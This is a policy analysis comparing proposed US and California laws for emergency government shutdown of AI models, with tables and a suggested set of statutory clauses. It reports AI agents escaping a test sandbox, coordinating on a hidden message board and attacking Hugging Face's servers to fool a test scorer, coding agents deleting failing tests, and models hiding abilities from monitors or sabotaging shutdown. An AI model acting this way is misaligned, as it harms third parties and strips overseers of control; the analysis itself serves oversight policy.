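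California's November 18 recommendations call for state safety standards and would allow emergency shutdowns, according to Bureau of AI. Anthropic circulated its own draft in October, which would have a judge decide on shutdowns.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy model bill | The executive branch | In an AI emergency | Published in 2024, never taken up |
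| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | After an incident | Introduced July 23 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce secretary | At an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced July 23 |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington | At an imminent threat to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage | Under revision |
| California's recommendations | The state | Before an imminent catastrophe | Not yet law |
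| FRONTIER Act, revised | The Commerce Department | When a model is dangerous | Trahan's bill, without Obernolte |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce secretary | At a "serious and immediate danger", or before an unsafe release | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator at Commerce | Before release, unless it approves the model | Introduced December 3 |

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed by early January will die with this Congress, and its sponsors will have to start again.

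### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The homeland security secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order, but neither could block it. The secretary would also have to determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a model down, or interference with one.
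- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A model hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

This trigger is too narrow in some ways and far too broad in others. It doesn't list theft of a model's weights by a person. The bill also leaves unclear whether misuse counts before anyone dies. A model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen is pursuing a goal its developer never intended. But it is also doing what its user asked, and the bill's examples of loss of control all involve a model that defies people.

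Read literally, the bill would also let the secretary issue an order over a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug, because that agent is pursuing an unintended goal. AI agents do things like this often enough that an official who wanted an incident could probably find one at any large developer. The main restraint is that the order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. The secretary does not have to give the company written reasons, and the bill does not specify how strong the evidence must be.

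After an order, the company must preserve the weights and the model's records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The government then verifies this by audit or inspection.

If the order arrives at noon on a Monday, the company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the company asks on Wednesday and has no answer by the following Monday, the bill treats the silence as a refusal. The company can also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court. That court took 200 days to decide Anthropic's supply-chain case, even after expediting it. The appeal clause mentions only the company, so a hospital that relied on the model could not appeal under it.

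The introduced text sets no end date for an order and no deadline for the required report to Congress. An order could therefore last until the secretary chose to lift it, and Congress might learn of it from the press before receiving the report.

A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. That fine is a severe threat to a company near the bill's threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue from the technology. But a company earning $36.5 billion a year from its models would take in $100 million a day, five times the maximum fine. For a company that size, the more effective sanction is a court order, which the attorney general can seek under a separate clause.

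### Whether it would have covered the events of 2026

*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face attack and Commerce's "awkward" use of an export law against Anthropic. But the bill fits neither event well, and the draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible for the attack.

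The bill's power to give orders applies only after a covered incident has happened. In June officials were worried about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, but as far as anyone has disclosed, no model had defied its developer or hurt anyone, so there was probably no covered incident. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised the bill for letting the government act on a "credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the bill, "credible risk" appears only in a list of things to consider when writing rules for companies' shutdown systems.

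The July attack was an incident, but the bill excludes anything that occurs during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The bill defines it as testing in a controlled environment but does not define "other structured testing".

The government could argue that the test legally ended when the agents left the sandbox, because nobody had designed the test to include Hugging Face's servers. The agents' message board also began during a training run, which may not count as testing. OpenAI could answer that the agents were working on test problems throughout and attacked Hugging Face to fool the test's scorer. The government has the better argument, because an exclusion for testing makes sense only while the test is contained. But a lawyer advising the secretary overnight could not be sure a court would agree.

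The bill may also fail to cover the unreleased research model that did most of the damage. To be covered, a company must offer "such technology" to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If each model counts separately, an unreleased one is never covered, and a new one is not covered in its first year. But a court might well read "technology" to mean a company's AI models as a group. The secretary could also close this gap by rule, because the bill requires yearly updates to the definitions of covered companies and technology. The bill gives the secretary no such power over the testing exclusion.

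If the bill did apply, an order on July 20 could have stopped the research model up to five days sooner than OpenAI did. The reporting duty might have helped more. Companies would have 15 days after learning of a covered incident to report it. A team at OpenAI saw agents on the internet without permission in late May. If the team's knowledge counted as the company's, a report to the government would have been due by mid-June, about a month before the attack.

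### How FRONTIER's provisional order differs

The July text of FRONTIER would let the commerce secretary act before an incident occurs. The emergency power covers a model whose "development, deployment, or internal use" presents an imminent catastrophic risk, so it reaches unreleased models, and it has no exclusion for tests. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

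The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without a hearing if there is no time for one. A final order would need a written finding with its factual basis.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary |
| Trigger | An incident has occurred | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
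| Standard of proof | None stated | A preliminary determination, then a written finding; "adequate evidence" at the hearing |
| Permitted orders | Proportionate action, including shutdown | Suspend or restrict all or part of a model's development or use |
| Internal models | Doubtful | Yes |
| Duration | No end date | 45 days at most for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable without limit |
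| Report to Congress | Required, with no deadline | A copy of the order within 3 days |
| Appeal | To the secretary within 48 hours; to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days | Hearing at Commerce, decided within 30 days of the request; a federal trial court only after a final order |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for a wilful violation |

On July 20, when OpenAI learned what its agents had done, the harm was far below $1 billion. But the agents had gained administrator access to servers that many developers rely on, and nobody had directed them to attack another company. The commerce secretary could plausibly have called that a material risk of much greater damage, and a plausible case is probably enough for a preliminary determination. The order would also have applied to any version that OpenAI made by modifying the same weights. OpenAI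 found another model from that family still running on July 29.

FRONTIER might have produced a warning before the attack. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a licensed outside reviewer with access to the company's records at any time. If the reviewer concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. A reviewer who reached that conclusion on July 5, when OpenAI found that someone had taken over its package server, would have had to report by July 8, two days before an agent found the Hugging Face credentials. However, the reviewer would first have had to recognise such a risk in evidence that OpenAI's own leaders misjudged. One of FRONTIER's cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted to add language on containing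 models to the bill's July text, according to Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

Some of FRONTIER's clauses are very good. Each order must list the criteria for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it when the company meets them. The secretary can't issue a second provisional order over the same conduct unless the facts are materially different. At the hearing, the company can see all the information the secretary relied on, and the secretary has the burden of proof.

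The definition of "imminent" is much weaker. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and because a catastrophic risk is itself defined as a risk, the harm doesn't have to be close. A model that might help someone build a weapon in ten years arguably presents that risk today.

The limits on courts are worse. Until the secretary issues a final order, courts may review a provisional one only to hear a claim that the law, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. The secretary could shut a company down for 45 days before it reached a judge, and if the secretary then let the order lapse, the company might never reach one. Under FRONTIER, the 18-day restrictions on Anthropic could have begun and ended without ordinary court review, although Commerce would have had to send Congress a copy of the order and offer Anthropic a hearing.

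### An exclusive power

FRONTIER's most unusual clause would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to block any other attempt. A president who tried another way would be acting against the will of Congress, which is the weakest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power.

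The clause covers actions with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which might include pressing a company to delay a release voluntarily. But it applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the official's reason. Commerce could still have used export controls against Anthropic by saying that it was acting to keep technology from foreign military intelligence.

The clause also doesn't bind the states. The July text would stop them from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but its list does not mention shutdown orders. If California acted on its recommendations, a company in San Francisco might receive state and federal orders with different terms. The difference would matter little if both orders required it to stop the model, but one might require it to keep a service running for hospitals while the other required it to shut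 everything down.

### What the newer bills would add

The SAFE AI Act might have had the best chance of catching the July incident early. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three broad bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally. An evaluator at OpenAI in late May could have seen the message board and reported it to someone outside the company.

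Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, the evaluators who could best say whether to use that power would not be in place until about July 2028. Some delay is reasonable, since the government has to hire people and write standards. But Congress could place a few interim evaluators at the largest companies within weeks.

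The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would have made little difference in July, because the research model was unreleased and the attack happened during internal testing. Licensing at release protects the public from dangerous products, but agents can escape long before release.

None of these proposals would clearly have helped Hugging Face, because it needed fuller access to a model and the shutdown clauses all deal with switching models off.

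### Arguments over the shutdown power

Supporters have a strong case that Congress should write the rules before it needs them. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process", and the June letter shows how officials act without either. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for acting before a crisis forced them to. Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll measured support for having that capability, which is easier to give than support for letting a particular official use it.

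Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network makes the commercial argument that brakes are the reason cars can go fast. This supports requiring companies to be able to stop their own models, because a customer would pay more for an agent with a reliable off switch. The argument is weaker for a government power to stop those models, because customers have to plan for the risk that it will be used.

FRONTIER's sponsors argue that the bill burdens only the companies that matter. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin calls it a targeted approach to a handful of companies. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, defends uniform national standards over fifty sets of state rules. But FRONTIER defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train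 it, and the regulator may raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the bill will not cover those models.

The sponsors of SAFE answer a different objection, that companies can be left to police themselves. Representative Sara Jacobs points out that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This is a good argument for outside evaluators, but it does not settle how much power their findings should give a cabinet secretary.

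Bureau of AI mainly criticises the proposals for assuming that someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe. It also asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to shut a model down, but not to practise doing so. A company might therefore discover during an emergency that its billing system or a hospital's alarm depends on the model.

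A vague trigger also makes it easier to punish companies the government dislikes. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had done this to Anthropic under a statute with a narrower trigger than either July bill. The Kill Switch Act would be easier to abuse because it counts so many ordinary failures as loss of control, and an official could choose whose failures to act on. FRONTIER has a different weakness, which is that it allows restrictions on "particular persons or categories of persons". That would be useful against a group of hackers, but nothing in the emergency section would stop a secretary from cutting off a newspaper.

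Both bills do too little for people who depend on a model. The Kill Switch Act is slightly better because it requires the company to notify users and the secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules. FRONTIER's emergency section does not require anyone to warn users or weigh the harm to them. It requires the secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a hospital might not learn of a provisional order until the model stopped working.

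Neither bill can do much about copies of a model that are abroad or already downloaded. FRONTIER goes a little further because its orders bind anyone who knowingly helps the developer do what the order forbids, which could include a cloud provider, but they would not affect a thief in another country. Supporters should not oversell the bills, but these gaps are a weak reason to oppose them, because most of the strongest American models still run mainly on computers that their developers own or rent.

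### Asking a judge first

Anthropic's draft bill would address the risk of abuse by taking the decision to block a model away from the executive. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a federal judge in Washington would decide, and the government could stop a model's release or use only if there were an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

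*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous release. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that the company would revise the draft. Anthropic also has an interest in making such orders hard to get, because it has been subject to one.

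Requiring the government to go to a judge first still makes sense for a planned release, because it usually has days or weeks to make its case. The rule works much less well when a model is already spreading. A judge can sometimes issue a temporary order within hours, but the government would first have to find a judge, explain the evidence and show that the threshold was met. In the first hours of an escape, officials may know only that the model is somewhere it should not be.

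### A model set of clauses

A better statute would combine FRONTIER's coverage of internal models with faster court review and a trigger that officials can check. The clauses below borrow the parts of the bills that work, but set much shorter time limits than FRONTIER does.

| Clause | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Trigger: a model is running outside its permitted environment and its developer can't stop it, or evidence shows that it is likely to contribute within days to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A test no longer counts as a test once the model leaves the test environment. | The Kill Switch Act waits for an incident and might exclude the July attack. FRONTIER's "imminent" can cover distant harm. |
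| Evidence: the official signs written reasons. The order lapses after 48 hours unless evaluators outside the agency, with access to the company's logs, confirm the facts. | Nobody outside the government could check its evidence against Anthropic in June. |
| Permitted orders: stop the model, cut its connections, and preserve the weights and logs. Officials may not take, use, retrain or delete the model, and must stop their own copies too. | An emergency could otherwise leave the government with sole use of a powerful model. |
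| Reach: the order covers unreleased models, modified versions and the cloud companies that run them. | An unreleased model did most of the damage in July, and OpenAI later found another version. |
| Equal treatment: the official must explain why similar models may stay on, and may not select users by their opinions. | Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech. |
| Dependent services: the developer warns hospitals and other critical users first if it safely can, and may keep an older, safe model running for them. | A sudden shutdown can kill people. |
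| Time limit: 7 days, or 21 with a judge's approval. A new order needs new evidence. | The Kill Switch Act has no end date, and FRONTIER allows endless renewals. |
| Disclosure: leaders of both parties get the order and the evidence within 3 days, and the public gets the order within a week. | The administration never published its review framework. |
| Court review: a hearing within 72 hours, where the government must prove its case. Users who depend on the model may take part. | FRONTIER could keep a company out of court for 45 days. |
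| Exclusivity: officials may not use another law to stop a model because of what it might do, whatever reason they give. | Commerce used an export law for a domestic shutdown. |
| Payment: the government compensates companies and users if an order had no basis, and covers claims against anyone who obeyed in good faith. | Closing a business without seizing it may otherwise cost the government nothing, and an engineer could face a lawsuit for obeying. |
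| Preparation: developers report an escape within 24 hours and rehearse a shutdown every year with the agency. | OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for weeks and let testing continue. |
| Expiry: the law ends after two years unless Congress renews it after a public report on every use. | Congress tends to renew powers when it doesn't know how officials use them. |

The trigger would still miss a model that hid its escape well. Making concealment a separate trigger would help, but models conceal small things fairly often, so officials could again find an incident whenever they wanted one. It would be safer to treat concealment as a reason for evaluators to investigate, and to allow an order only if they find that the model has left its environment or threatens serious harm.

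Early court review also risks putting a dangerous model back online, because after 72 hours the government may have only fragments of the evidence and a judge might demand proof. Accepting weaker evidence at the first hearing would reduce this risk, but the government would then win most first hearings.

Compensation discourages careless orders, but it may also make an honest official hesitate over the cost when speed matters most. Paying it from a general fund instead of the agency's budget would reduce that hesitation while still making the cost public.

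The hardest choice is whether to make the statute the only source of emergency power over AI. If Congress leaves other laws available, officials will probably use whichever has the fewest safeguards. If Congress rules them all out, a crisis that the drafters did not foresee could leave officials with no lawful way to act, and they would have to break the law openly and ask for forgiveness. Exclusivity is probably still the better risk, provided the statute's trigger is broad enough to make such cases rare.
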